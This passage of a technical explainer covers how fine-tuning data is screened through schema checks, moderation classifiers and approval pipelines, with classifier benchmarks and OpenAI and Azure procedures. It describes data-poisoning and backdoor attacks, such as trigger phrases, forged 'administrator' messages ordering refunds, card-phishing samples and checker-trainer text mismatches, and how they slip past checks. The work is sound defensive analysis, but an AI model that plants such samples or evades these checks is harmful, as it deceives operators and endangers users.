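| Record | What it contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | The assistant explains the company's refund policy correctly | Passes |
| B | A message with the role `administrator` orders the assistant to approve every refund, and the assistant agrees | Fails rule 3 |
| C | The messages are the same as in A, but an extra field, `notes`, contains a paragraph of text | Fails rule 1 |
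| D | The assistant politely asks the guest to email a card number and security code to an outside address | Passes |

Record B would fail even if the administrator's message were a friendly greeting. The extra field in Record C may contain only a support agent's remark about the case, and the operator can repair the record by deleting that field. AWS's script would not have flagged an extra field like this.

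Record D would train the model to help a fraudster, but it has the same fields and roles as record A and could be just as long. The company could add a rule that answers may contain only its own email addresses. That rule would catch D, but not a version in which the assistant asks the guest to type the card number into the chat.

### Why the checker and the trainer must read the same text

The security argument for a schema is that a list of accepted forms is easier to maintain than a list of forbidden ones. Nobody can foresee every place where an attacker might put text, but a closed schema excludes all places except the few that training needs. In the example, a contributor's free text can enter only through `content`, but 4,000 characters in that field leave room for almost any lie, instruction or trigger.

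The schema's main contribution to security is therefore probably the help it gives the moderation classifier. If everything the model will learn sits in known fields, the operator can pass all of it to the classifier. Let b be the bytes of a record, C(b) the text that the checking program extracts from them and T(b) the text that the trainer uses. The classifier's verdict on C(b) applies to what the model learns only if

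$$C(b)=T(b)$$

Ordinary settings can break this equality. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices*, its service truncates examples that are too long, keeping the first 65,536 tokens for GPT-4.1. If a long answer ends with a correction, the classifier may assess the whole answer while the model trains on a version that lacks the correction. The same guide describes an optional `weight` field that turns off learning from an assistant message when set to 0. The effect of a conversation with one bad reply and one good one therefore depends on which reply has a weight of 0. Nova 2 also learns from the assistant's written reasoning if the record includes any, so the classifier has to receive that reasoning too.

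The tokenizer can also cause a mismatch. NVIDIA points out that tokenizer files are easily edited plain text, so someone with enough access could change how text becomes tokens without changing any records.

One solution is for the checking program to normalise the values, reject any that are too long, and write only the accepted ones to a new file. The classifier and the trainer then both work from that file, and the operator hashes the file, the tokenizer and the chat template. The operator should compare token IDs as well as text, because a reserved token and a run of ordinary tokens can represent the same characters, as Zhan and colleagues showed.

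### Loading data without running code

None of these rules helps if opening the file is itself dangerous. A JSON parser only builds text, numbers, lists and objects, but loading a Python pickle file can run code, and some datasets come with a script that downloads and assembles the records. Such code runs before any schema check, usually with the permissions of whoever opened the file, so an attacker may not need to poison the model. The code could steal passwords, switch off the check, or give the checker clean records and the trainer different ones.

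Tokenizers can carry the same risk. Yang and colleagues started from the 400 most downloaded text-generation repositories on a public site and had to leave out 24 because their tokenizers would not load without running code from the repository. An operator can refuse such files as well, or convert them once on an isolated machine, keep only the resulting data, and run the usual checks on it.

If a record links to an image, whoever controls the web address can replace the image after the schema check. AWS requires Nova 2 images to be in the same storage area as the dataset, so the owner of an outside website cannot swap them.

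### Rules about meaning

Some automatic rules restrict an answer's meaning as well as its form. If a model's only job is to sort messages into "threat", "complaint" and "other", the operator can require every answer to be one of those three words. Someone who knows the task has to write this rule, but a program can then apply it.

It restricts content far more than a length limit does. A choice among k labels carries at most log₂ k bits of information, which is about 1.6 bits for three labels. An answer of 500 tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can carry up to

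$$500\times\log_2(100{,}000)\approx 8{,}300\ \text{bits}$$

A rule that allows only a fixed set of labels as answers would reject all the harmful answers that Qi and colleagues used, as well as the German answers in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiment. But an attacker can still label threats as "other", either throughout the data or only when a trigger appears. The users' messages also remain free text.

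*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) shows how much damage a wrong label can do when everything else in a record is right. The models predict a missing label in a table from other rows supplied at prediction time, so the attack involved no fine-tuning. Adding one exact copy of the target row with the wrong label reversed most predictions that had been correct, and adding a few copies reversed almost all of them. A copy with the right label changed almost none. Accuracy on the other rows hardly changed, so an operator monitoring overall accuracy would have noticed little.

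A fixed-label rule would accept all of those poisoned rows. For fine-tuning data, the operator can also compare messages without their labels to find repeated messages and messages that appear with two conflicting labels. Rules narrower than a list of words also have limits, because answers made up only of numbers have passed a trait from one model to another in experiments on subliminal learning.

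### What research on data validation has tested

Research on data validation in machine learning has mostly dealt with engineering faults. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) described a system at Google that hundreds of product teams used to check several petabytes of data a day. It compared each row with a schema of types and loose limits, such as a ban on negative ages. *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2021) notes that Google's tool can also derive a schema from earlier datasets. When new data deviates from the schema, the user decides whether to correct the data or change the schema. A derived schema is convenient for catching faults but risky against an attacker, because if the earlier data was poisoned, the schema would treat the poison as normal.

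Meta's experience suggests that structural rules miss many faults even when nobody is trying to evade them. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, call schema validation "necessary but not sufficient". Meta already used it, but it did not reliably catch the faults that damaged its models. Engineers silenced another check, which alerted them when the share of filled-in values in a column fell by more than 30%, because it raised so many false alarms. Shankar and colleagues built a system that compares summaries of new data with those from many earlier periods. In a test on Instagram data, its precision, the share of alerts that pointed to a real problem, was on average 2.1 times that of an existing method. These faults were accidental and occurred in tables with up to tens of thousands of columns. Text from an attacker who has read the schema should be harder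 to catch.

No published experiment seems to have trained the same starting model on poisoned data with and without a schema check, then compared the harm. The closest test is in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), which mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign mathematics examples. It tested three programs that look for unusual text and a language model that judged each example's quality, but no schema check. Even the most promising method missed most of the poisoned examples.

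The attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo by Qi and colleagues and by Souly and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that poisoned samples can pass a structural check. Customers can tune that model only through a hosted service with a required chat format, so the poisoned samples must have met the service's structural rules. A schema might do more against attacks that depend on unusual structure, such as forged message boundaries, but nobody appears to have measured that in fine-tuning.

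## Moderation classifiers: judging what a training sample says

Record D met every rule in the travel company's schema but would have trained the model to ask guests for their card details. Catching it requires a check on what the text means. People could read every sample in a small file, but for thousands of samples a moderation classifier is much cheaper.

### From text to score to verdict

A classifier with fixed categories gives each text one score per category. OpenAI's moderation service has 13 categories, all of them kinds of harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content or violence. If $s_c(x)$ is the score of text x in category c, and $\tau_c$ is the threshold for that category, the classifier flags the text when at least one score reaches its threshold:

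$$\text{flag}(x)\iff s_c(x)\ge\tau_c\ \text{ for at least one } c$$

Operators can set each category's threshold separately. OpenAI gives the example of a creative-writing platform that raises its thresholds for some sensitive topics. Because a single category is enough to flag a sample, thirteen categories that each flag 0.1% of harmless samples could together flag up to 1.3%.

*Shieldstral* (2026) describes a simple way to produce a score. The model receives a text and a yes/no question, such as whether the text promotes violence. A language model calculates its next-token probabilities from numbers called logits, one for each possible token. Shieldstral uses only the logits for "yes" and "no":

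$$s=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

With logits of 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the score is 0.88. Shieldstral flags this text because its threshold is 0.5. The share of samples with this score that are harmful may not be 88%, and the operator can find it out only by checking samples with known labels.

Published tests usually combine two measures of accuracy. Recall is the share of harmful samples that the classifier flags, so it equals one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of flagged samples that really are harmful. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

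$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

A classifier with 90% precision and 60% recall has the same F1 score, 0.72, as one with 60% precision and 90% recall, but the second would leave far fewer harmful samples in a training set.

### Fixed categories and written policies

Developers build a classifier with fixed categories by labelling thousands of examples under a policy and training the model on them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the classifier never receives the policy itself and can only infer it from the examples. Developers therefore have to retrain the classifier when the policy changes.

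OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models, takes a written policy and the text, writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. An operator can change the rules by editing the policy, and can read the reasoning to look for the cause of a mistake. Shieldstral also lets the operator define the harm, but it returns a score without written reasoning. *RePolicy* (2026) lists two more adaptable models, DynaGuard and Granite Guardian 4.1, and classes Llama Guard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard as having predefined categories.

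The adaptable models have a clear advantage when the operator's rules differ from the usual categories. For *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) extracted safety rules from AI regulations and policy documents in 13 language settings, then wrote requests that broke a rule but sounded like ordinary professional enquiries. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model flagged 72% of them, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B flagged 4% and OpenAI's fixed-category service flagged none. However, only gpt-oss-safeguard received the relevant rule with each request.

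A second test isolated the effect of the written rule and showed that it helps considerably. Zhao and colleagues trained their own model, BabelGuard-7B, without any examples for a tenth of the rules, then tested it on those rules. It flagged 56% of the disguised requests without the rule and 72% with it. For harmful answers, the share rose from 27% to 42%, so more than half still passed. False positives did not increase in either case.

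Adaptable models can be less accurate than fixed-category models on ordinary harms. On six older multilingual benchmarks, the fixed-category PolyGuard-Qwen averaged an F1 of 0.77, compared with 0.71 for gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled samples can still outperform its reasoning models. Applying several policies at once is harder still. In an OpenAI test that counted a text as correct only if the verdict was right under every policy, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% and GPT-5 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

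Pasting a policy into a fixed-category model does not make it adaptable either. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. On a random sample of posts, Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14, while the general model its developers built it from reached 0.44. Supplying Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap. Adding specific rules and exceptions did help general models, roughly halving the share of posts they flagged and improving F1 by up to 25%.

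### Current models and their scores

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) compiles results for judging models' answers on six English benchmarks and on PolyGuardPrompts, a test in 17 languages. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

| Model | Year | How the operator sets the rules | English | 17 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 2026 | Fixed | 83.6 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 2025 | Fixed | 83.6 | 77.6 |
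| Shieldstral | 2026 | Written question | 82.5 | 78.3 |
| WildGuard | 2024 | Fixed | 81.4 | 63.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 2025 | Written policy | 80.9 | 80.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 2026 | Written policy | 80.2 | 75.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | Fixed | 68.9 | 53.4 |

The two HaloGuard figures are for separate English and multilingual versions. In the last column, the figures for Shieldstral, gpt-oss-safeguard and Nemotron come from a slightly different set of samples. WildGuard's score suggests that the best classifiers have improved little in English since 2024, while the gains in other languages have been much larger.

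HaloGuard's lead deserves some scepticism because Lenin and colleagues wrote corrective training data after studying the model's errors on the same benchmarks used to score it, and they chose its thresholds on those benchmarks too. When they chose the thresholds on one half of each English benchmark and scored the other half, F1 fell only to 83.3, but that test does not remove the advantage from the corrective data.

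The benchmarks also contain mistakes. Lenin and colleagues examined 3,107 errors by an intermediate version of their model and attributed 19.4% to wrong benchmark labels and 18.1% to disagreements over policy, with some overlap. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that an English benchmark labelled too much benign text as harmful. In *BabelSafe*, individual human annotators agreed with the official label for 88.1% of the simplest requests but only 72.6% of the answers. A difference of one or two points between classifiers is therefore a poor reason to choose one over the other.

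### Weak languages and specialised subjects

A classifier that performs well on average over 17 languages can still be seriously weak in one of them. The multilingual HaloGuard missed 4.6% of harmful answers in English, 12.0% in Thai and 22.2% in Hindi. Its false positive rate was also higher in Hindi, at 12.8% against 4.7% in English, so lowering the threshold for Hindi to catch more harmful answers would add to an already high rate of false positives.

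Older models can look accurate in other languages because they flag so little. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 had a precision of about 95% on two multilingual sets of requests, but a recall of only 58% on one and 29% on the other. OpenAI published multilingual results for gpt-oss-safeguard in chat, but the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) notes that these do not directly measure classification under a policy.

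Better training data may reduce such gaps. Zhao and colleagues wrote BabelSafe's examples directly in each language instead of translating them, and BabelGuard-7B's F1 on disguised requests was between 0.88 and 0.93 in all 13 settings. Those settings included neither Hindi nor Thai, so an operator with Hindi data would still need a Hindi test set.

Technical vocabulary causes similar failures in English. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value that a lender assigns to an asset. Someone who asks how to hide large haircuts is asking for help with deception, but a general classifier may not flag the request. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test set of such material from finance, medicine and law, and trained a specialised classifier.

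| Classifier | F1 on prompts, all three subjects | F1 on medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 14.1% | 4.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1% | 81.9% |
| WildGuard | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| ExpGuard | 93.3% | 86.2% |

Choi and colleagues used much the same procedure to produce ExpGuard's training data and the test, and experts verified only the financial labels. Both probably favour ExpGuard. Its specialised training data clearly mattered, though, because without it the score on prompts fell to 85.3%, about level with WildGuard. Commercial services can fail on other test sets too. On requests that broke one set of financial rules, *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports an F1 of zero for Azure's service and 0.684 for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail.

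A classifier's score can depend more on the choice of test than on the subject. In *PGuard* (2026), which compares many current classifiers, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B has an F1 of 0.95 on one set of dangerous biology questions and 0.09 on another, WMDP, whose questions resemble an exam on hazardous knowledge. Classifiers may reasonably treat such questions as ordinary science, but a company that wants to keep this knowledge out of its model would count each one that gets through as a miss.

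### Judging what the model will learn

A chat moderator decides whether a person should receive a text. An operator screening training data needs to know what the model will learn from the text, which may be useful even if the text is unpleasant.

The operator also has more time to screen training data than to moderate a live chat. HaloGuard 2.0 scores an answer token by token so it can interrupt a chatbot before the user has read much harmful text. A training file already contains the whole answer, and no user is waiting for it. Majumdar and colleagues found that Gemma 4, an open-weight model, judged about 49 posts a minute, with text and images, under their most detailed policy. At that speed, 10,000 samples would take about three and a half hours. A reasoning model that is too slow for live chat may therefore be practical for training data.

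How well moderation works depends as much on which text the classifier judges as on which model is used. An operator can submit the prompt, the answer, the two together or the whole conversation. Judging prompts alone tends to remove refusals of harmful requests and keep harmful answers to innocent questions, and a classifier can make the same mistake even when it receives both the prompt and the answer.

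Lenin and colleagues tested an early version of HaloGuard 2.0 on 332 pairs of answers. Each pair responded to a single prompt, with one answer that stayed safe and one that became harmful partway through. The classifier flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of the pairs. It flagged both answers in 45.8%, neither in 40.4% and never the safe one alone, which suggests that its classifications were based on the prompt. In its training data, about 98% of the harmful answers were harmful from the first token, so training had rarely required it to use later tokens. Lenin and colleagues then trained a copy on matched safe and harmful answers and averaged its weights with the original's. The averaged model produced 38% fewer false positives on the English benchmarks.

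Judging answers alone has the opposite weakness. "That sounds like a good plan" is harmless after a question about a holiday but dangerous after a hint of suicide. *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi et al., 2026) measured how well classifiers recognise bad answers in fine-tuning data when the harm depends on context. An older OpenAI moderation model caught 83.7% of biased opinions and 69.5% of answers that agreed with a toxic message, but only 36.5% of answers that overlooked a risk to the user. Google's Perspective service caught 19.7% of that last group.

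Whole conversations give a classifier the most context but may be too long for it. Lenin and colleagues trained HaloGuard on texts of up to 2,048 tokens, while Amazon's Nova 2 accepts training samples of up to 32,000. An operator would have to split long samples into overlapping parts, and could still miss a harm that depends on two distant passages. HaloGuard's training data also contained only final answers, so its test scores are weak evidence of how well it judges samples that include written reasoning.

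The next table shows the verdicts a classifier should reach if it applies each unit and policy correctly. The last column uses a policy the operator wrote for the dataset.

| Sample | Prompt alone | Answer alone | Both, general harm policy | Both, policy for this dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous request, refusal | Flag | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Threat, labelled "threat" | Flag | Pass | Probably flag | Pass |
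| Threat, labelled "harmless" | Flag | Pass | Probably flag | Flag |
| Question about a child's medicine, answer with ten times the right dose | Pass | Probably pass | Probably pass | Flag, if the classifier has the right dose |

Adding the answer to the prompt is enough to correct the verdict on the refusal. The threat detector also needs a different policy, because a general one may flag the threat whatever the label. The operator could write: "User messages may contain threats. Flag the sample if its label does not match the message." This policy is suitable only if the software does not also train the model on the users' messages.

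Judging the medical answer requires knowledge that a policy may not contain. Choi and colleagues include "unqualified professional advice" among their harm categories, which covers medical answers. But unqualified advice can be correct, and an answer that sounds expert can give the wrong dose. If the policy includes a table of permitted doses, the classifier can check the answer against it.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

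Most training files contain few harmful samples, so even an accurate classifier's flags can be unreliable. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 samples are harmful, and that the classifier has a miss rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 45 harmful samples and misses 5. It also flags about 100 of the 9,950 harmless samples, so only 45 of about 145 flags are correct, a precision of 31%.

In general, if a share π of the samples is harmful, m is the miss rate and f is the false positive rate, then

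$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m)+(1-\pi)f}$$

Here π, the share of harmful samples, is 0.5%. If half of the samples were harmful, the same classifier would have a precision of about 99%. Benchmarks often contain a large share of harmful samples, so their precision figures can be far too high for a training file.

Majumdar and colleagues observed this effect on real posts. Among posts that Bluesky had already labelled, human reviewers judged 83.7% unsafe, and the four models compared had a precision of 0.87 or 0.88. In a random sample, where only 2.7% of posts were unsafe, the models' precision fell to between 0.31 and 0.55. The random sample contained just 27 unsafe posts, so these figures are uncertain, but the drop is much too large to be sampling error.

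The next table compares the original filter with a looser one (higher threshold) and a stricter one (lower threshold) on the same 10,000 samples. The error rates are invented.

| Filter | Miss rate | False positive rate | Harmful samples left | Harmless samples flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 30% | 0.1% | 15 | 10 | 78% |
| Original | 10% | 1% | 5 | 100 | 31% |
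| Stricter | 2% | 5% | 1 | 498 | 9% |

The stricter filter catches four more harmful samples than the original but raises about 400 more false alarms. Reviewing every flag at one a minute would take about nine hours instead of less than two and a half. The extra work may be justified, because a few dozen poisoned samples can plant a backdoor. Deleting every flagged sample without review would remove only 5% of the file, but those samples might be the ones the company most needs.

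A false positive rate of 1% may be too low an estimate for real conversations. In *PGuard*'s comparison, five widely used classifiers flagged between 0.2% and 0.6% of the prompts in Alpaca, the collection of general instructions, but between 5% and 15% of those in WildChat, which contains real conversations with chatbots. *PGuard* counts all of these as false positives, although some of the real users may have asked for something harmful. If the false positive rate for a company's chat logs were 10%, the classifier in the example would flag 995 harmless samples and only 4% of its flags would be correct.

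The miss rate is even less dependable, because it is an average over many kinds of harm and an attacker's samples may not be typical. If all 50 harmful samples were answers that overlooked a risk to the user, the older OpenAI model that Cheruvu and colleagues tested would miss about 32 of them on average, not five. An ordinary harm classifier would probably miss nearly all of the harmless-looking German answers in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiment.

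Combining two classifiers can reduce the false alarms. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs a small, fast model with high recall, then uses a reasoning model to review what the first model flags. Suppose a second model reviews the samples flagged by the stricter filter and confirms 95% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. About 47 harmful samples and 25 harmless ones remain flagged, so 65% of the flags are correct and only three harmful samples get through.

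*PGuard* acknowledges that the second model reviews only what the first has flagged, so it can improve precision but cannot catch anything the first missed. In *PGuard*'s test, the first stage flagged 0.215% of Alpaca's answers, and the second reduced that to 0.056%.

### Over-blocking and its remedies

False positives do the most damage in fields where legitimate work involves dangerous subjects. Lenin and colleagues mention a nurse who asks about overdose thresholds, a security engineer who must understand an exploit to fix it, and a historian of chemical attacks in the First World War. A criminal lawyer's files are also full of violence and fraud. If a filter deletes such samples, the tuned model may be weakest on the questions professionals bought it to answer.

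The damage can be uneven, judging by *PGuard*'s figures. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B flagged 0.4% of Alpaca's prompts but 12.9% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a benchmark of requests that merely sound dangerous. It flagged only 1.8% of XSTest's harmless answers, which is another reason to include the answer in what the classifier judges. But PolyGuard-Qwen did worse on answers, flagging 21.8% of the harmless ones in XSTest compared with 3.8% of the harmless prompts.

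Safety researchers' data often pairs harmful requests with refusals, and a filter that removes these pairs also removes their protective effect. Over-blocking also gives developers a reason to loosen the filter or train elsewhere without one.

One way to reduce false positives is to retrain the classifier on harmless examples it has wrongly flagged. Lenin and colleagues tried this with 19,033 borderline answers labelled as safe. False positives fell by half, but recall fell by 17 percentage points because the classifier began to treat whole subjects as safe. They got better results by pairing each safe answer with a harmful answer to the same prompt.

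Human review is the most direct remedy, and by the arithmetic above it is feasible for a file of moderate size. The reviewers need to know the subject, because a general moderator could tell that a threat has the right label but might not notice a wrong dose. Even careful reviewers disagree about borderline cases, as the 72.6% agreement on BabelSafe's answers illustrates. Majumdar and colleagues had two people judge each post independently and a third settle disagreements, a sensible procedure for the samples that matter most.

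A policy fitted to the customer's purpose can prevent many false alarms. *Shieldstral* notes that content appropriate in a cybersecurity research tool could be very harmful on a mental-health service. The model achieved an F1 of 91.3% on a test of adapting to new categories, but language models generated the test material, so real policies may prove harder. A fitted policy also creates a security risk. If it permits working exploit code because the customer defends networks, it also permits that code from a customer who attacks them, since the text of the sample may be identical.

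Vetted access deals with that problem by using information from outside the text. The service confirms who the customer is and what the model is for, then applies the looser policy only to that customer's files. A hospital could then train on overdose cases that the service would reject from an anonymous account. Vetting adds work and delay, and may exclude independent researchers who have no institution to vouch for them. It also doesn't stop an outsider from planting samples in an honest customer's data. The hospital's file would still need checking, and a planted sample about overdoses would be harder to notice under the looser policy.

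## From upload to release: how the two checks are joined

A schema check and a moderation classifier each evaluate one record at a time. The operator has to combine thousands of results into one decision about the file, then make sure that the trainer uses exactly the records that passed.

### The procedure

1. Quarantine the file. Store the upload where the training program cannot read it, and record its hash, who sent it and when.
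2. Parse and normalise it. Read the file with a parser that cannot run code, and write the values in one standard form.
3. Validate the schema. Set aside every record that breaks a rule.
4. Score the content. Give the classifier all the text the model will learn from, with enough context to judge it.
5. Decide. Keep, remove or review each flagged sample, then accept or reject the file as a whole.
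6. Freeze the approved version. Write the accepted records to a new file and hash it, along with the tokenizer and the chat template.
7. Train. Compute the hashes again and start only if they match.
8. Test the tuned model, including any intermediate copy that someone could put into service.
9. Release the model if it passes. Otherwise block it and go back to the data.

The procedure protects nothing if staff can bypass it. In one Microsoft design for large companies, data scientists cannot log in to the training resource. They submit datasets through an automated pipeline, and the tuned models then go to separate resources for deployment.

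### Why structure comes first

The order of the checks matters because step 2 rewrites the record, and the classifier has to score the rewritten version that the trainer will use. If both checks read the same text and only accepted or rejected records, the same records would pass in either order.

The classifier also depends on the schema to distinguish the prompt from the answer and to receive all the text in the record.

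Speed is a lesser reason for checking structure first. A program can check thousands of records in seconds, and setting aside the broken ones leaves fewer for the much slower classifier to process.

### Why an edit needs a new check

An approval covers one exact version of a file. Even correcting a typing error afterwards changes the hash, so step 7 stops the training. The program cannot distinguish a corrected spelling from a new email address in a refund policy without checking the record again.

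Deleting harmless records can make a file more dangerous. If someone had removed the refusals from the mixed file that Qi and colleagues used, the tuned model would have complied with far more harmful requests.

Joining two approved files also requires a new decision. Suppose each contains 30 planted samples that the classifier missed. Either file alone might not be enough to plant a backdoor, but the joined file has 60 planted samples, which is within the range that worked for Souly and colleagues. After an edit or a merge, the operator only has to run the sample-level checks on new and changed records, then repeat every count and comparison that involves the whole file.

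The checks also change, so the operator should record which version of each one approved the file. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reported that a fine-tuned model had failed the company's tests, although an earlier model trained with the same data, settings and random seed had passed. A reply said OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again.

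### Drop the sample, reject the file or ask a person

Dropping flagged samples is the simplest rule, and it prevents a few bad records from holding up a whole file. But if an attacker plants 50 samples and the classifier catches 45, those 45 are strong evidence of an attack. A program that silently deletes them discards that evidence and trains on the other five. Silent deletion also gives honest customers a different dataset from the one they designed. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a researcher training a model to classify political discourse objected that dropping posts would make the new model impossible to compare with earlier ones.

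A second rule rejects the file when the share of flagged samples exceeds a limit. The classifier that produced about 145 flags in the earlier example would produce about 100 on a clean file of the same size. Chance typically moves either number by only about 10, so a limit of 120 flags would nearly always separate the two files. But the operator has to know the false positive rate for this kind of data. If it is 1.5% instead of 1%, a clean file will produce about 150 flags and be rejected.

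Raw flags are better limited by their share of the file, because false positives grow with file size. Samples that a reviewer has confirmed as harmful are better limited by number, because the absolute number mattered most in the backdoor experiments. A 1% limit would allow 10 such samples in a file of 1,000 and 1,000 in a file of 100,000.

Rejecting the whole file is reasonable if the customer wrote all of it, but if an outsider contaminated the data, the customer is penalised for someone else's actions. A contributor could even stop a company's training on purpose by adding a few openly harmful records.

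Sending flagged samples to a person is the most accurate rule if the reviewer knows the subject, but it is also the slowest. It doesn't catch samples the filter missed, because the reviewer never reads them. Operators can combine the rules. For example, in *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, someone writing for OpenAI told wguo6358 that the service skipped some image examples and trained on the rest, but blocked the entire file over outright violations.

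### One file of 10,000 records

In this invented example, a travel company uploads 10,000 customer-service records from several contractors. Unknown to the company, 80 are harmful. Of these, 20 contain an instruction to the assistant to approve refunds, in a message with the role `administrator`. In another 40, the assistant asks guests to send card details to an outside address. The last 20 pair a trigger phrase with a harmless-looking answer.

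The company rejects the file if the classifier flags more than 3% of the records, and holds it for investigation if reviewers confirm that more than 10 are harmful.

| Step | Records before | Removed | Records after | Harmful records left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parse and normalise | 10,000 | 12 | 9,988 | 80 |
| Validate the schema | 9,988 | 108 | 9,880 | 60 |
| Score and review | 9,880 | 38 | 9,842 | 25 |
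| Decide on the file | 9,842 | 105 | 9,737 | 20 |

The parser cannot read 12 lines from a broken export. Another 308 records then fail the schema check, including all 20 with an `administrator`. The only fault in 200 of the others is an extra field. The company deletes that field and sends those records back to step 2, and they all pass the second time, so the schema check removes 108 records.

The classifier applies a policy written for this dataset, which forbids requests for card details. It flags 36 of the 40 harmful requests, none of the trigger samples, and 98 harmless records. Reviewing these 134 records, 1.4% of the file, takes a little over two hours at one a minute. The reviewer confirms 35 of the 36 harmful records but clears the other by mistake, and wrongly removes three harmless ones.

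The 35 confirmed records exceed the limit of 10, so the company looks up who supplied them. All came from one contractor's account, which also supplied 105 of the records still in the file. The company removes those too. It loses 100 good records but also removes the five card requests that the classifier and the reviewer had let through.

The company freezes the remaining 9,737 records and trains the model. It then asks the model 200 questions about payments and allows at most four harmful answers. The model gives one, so the company releases the model. The training data still included the 20 trigger samples, which came from a different account. They might be too few to plant a backdoor in a file of this size, or just enough, depending on the training settings. The test cannot show whether they did, because none of the 200 questions contains the trigger.

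A bad model can also pass a small test by luck. If the model's true rate of harmful answers were 3%, above the company's 2% limit, it would still pass a 200-question test, with four or fewer harmful answers, about 28% of the time. Using more questions would reduce that risk.

### OpenAI's two checks

OpenAI checks the training file before the job starts. According to the rejection message a developer quotes in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, the file either "contains too many examples" that violate OpenAI's usage policies or attempts to create outputs that violate them. The message does not give a number for "too many".

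OpenAI tests the tuned model in 13 categories, most of which its public moderation tool also covers. The others include propaganda, sensitive data and advice that violates OpenAI's policies. Each category has its own pass threshold. If OpenAI blocks the model, the customer can find out which categories it failed and add training data to correct the failures. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own tests for their particular use.

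Separate thresholds help because a good average cannot hide a serious fault in one category, but they also give a sound model more chances to fail. If it had an independent 1% chance of failing each of the 13 categories by bad luck, it would fail at least one about 12% of the time.

The second check can reject a model whose data passed the first. In *This fine-tuned model was blocked due to its tendency to produce outputs*, a developer described tuning GPT-4o on 1,000 preferred answers without trouble. The same answers, paired with 1,000 rejected ones for preference tuning, passed the file check, but OpenAI blocked the resulting model. The developer saw nothing wrong with the data. The model may still have had a real fault, since Cao and colleagues found that benign data often weakens refusals, or the block may have been a false alarm.

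Such late rejections are frustrating and can be expensive. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, a developer, thomas11, complained that OpenAI had blocked a $500 job for harassment, although the data taught only a specialised programming language. The developer said OpenAI's automated support later replied that the company had never charged for the failed job.

OpenAI is now closing the service. It stopped accepting jobs from organisations new to fine-tuning on May 7, 2026, and from those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days on July 2. The remaining customers will no longer be able to create self-serve fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, which for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will be on January 14, 2027.

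### Azure's fixed limits

Some of those customers may move to Microsoft's Azure cloud. In *Fine-tune gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini only on Microsoft Foundry*, Microsoft employee davevoutila (2026) announced that existing customers could continue to tune those two OpenAI models there.

Azure also checks the data first and the model later. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* covers four kinds of harm: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the training data contains harmful content above a set severity, the job fails before training. After training, an automated system holds simulated conversations with the model, and Microsoft refuses to deploy the model if harmful answers exceed an acceptable rate. The customer pays nothing for a job that fails either check.

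That page describes only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. A later Microsoft page, updated in October 2025, confirms that the company still tests tuned models and logs only whether a model is deployable. An April 2026 copy of Microsoft's fine-tuning guide lists GPT-4.1 and four open-weight models among those customers can tune. The guide also describes an automatic check of each file's format, encoding and size. A customer who pauses a job can deploy the partly trained model only after a safety evaluation, so customers cannot avoid testing by deploying a model before training ends.

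Microsoft's guide understates the risk of small files. It requires at least ten training examples and says that ten are too few to noticeably influence a model's answers. The ten-example attack by Qi and colleagues contradicts that claim.

Customers cannot change Azure's thresholds for training, even if Microsoft has allowed them to loosen the filters on a deployed model. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, asked for help after a training job failed even though her organisation had permission to modify its content filters. The check had found 70 cases of violence in the validation file, which holds examples for measuring progress during training. She could not delete them because her organisation was building a classifier that needed them. This is a real case of the threat detector's problem. Fixed thresholds stop customers from switching off the protection,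 but they also rule out vetted exceptions.

### Amazon, Google and open-weight services

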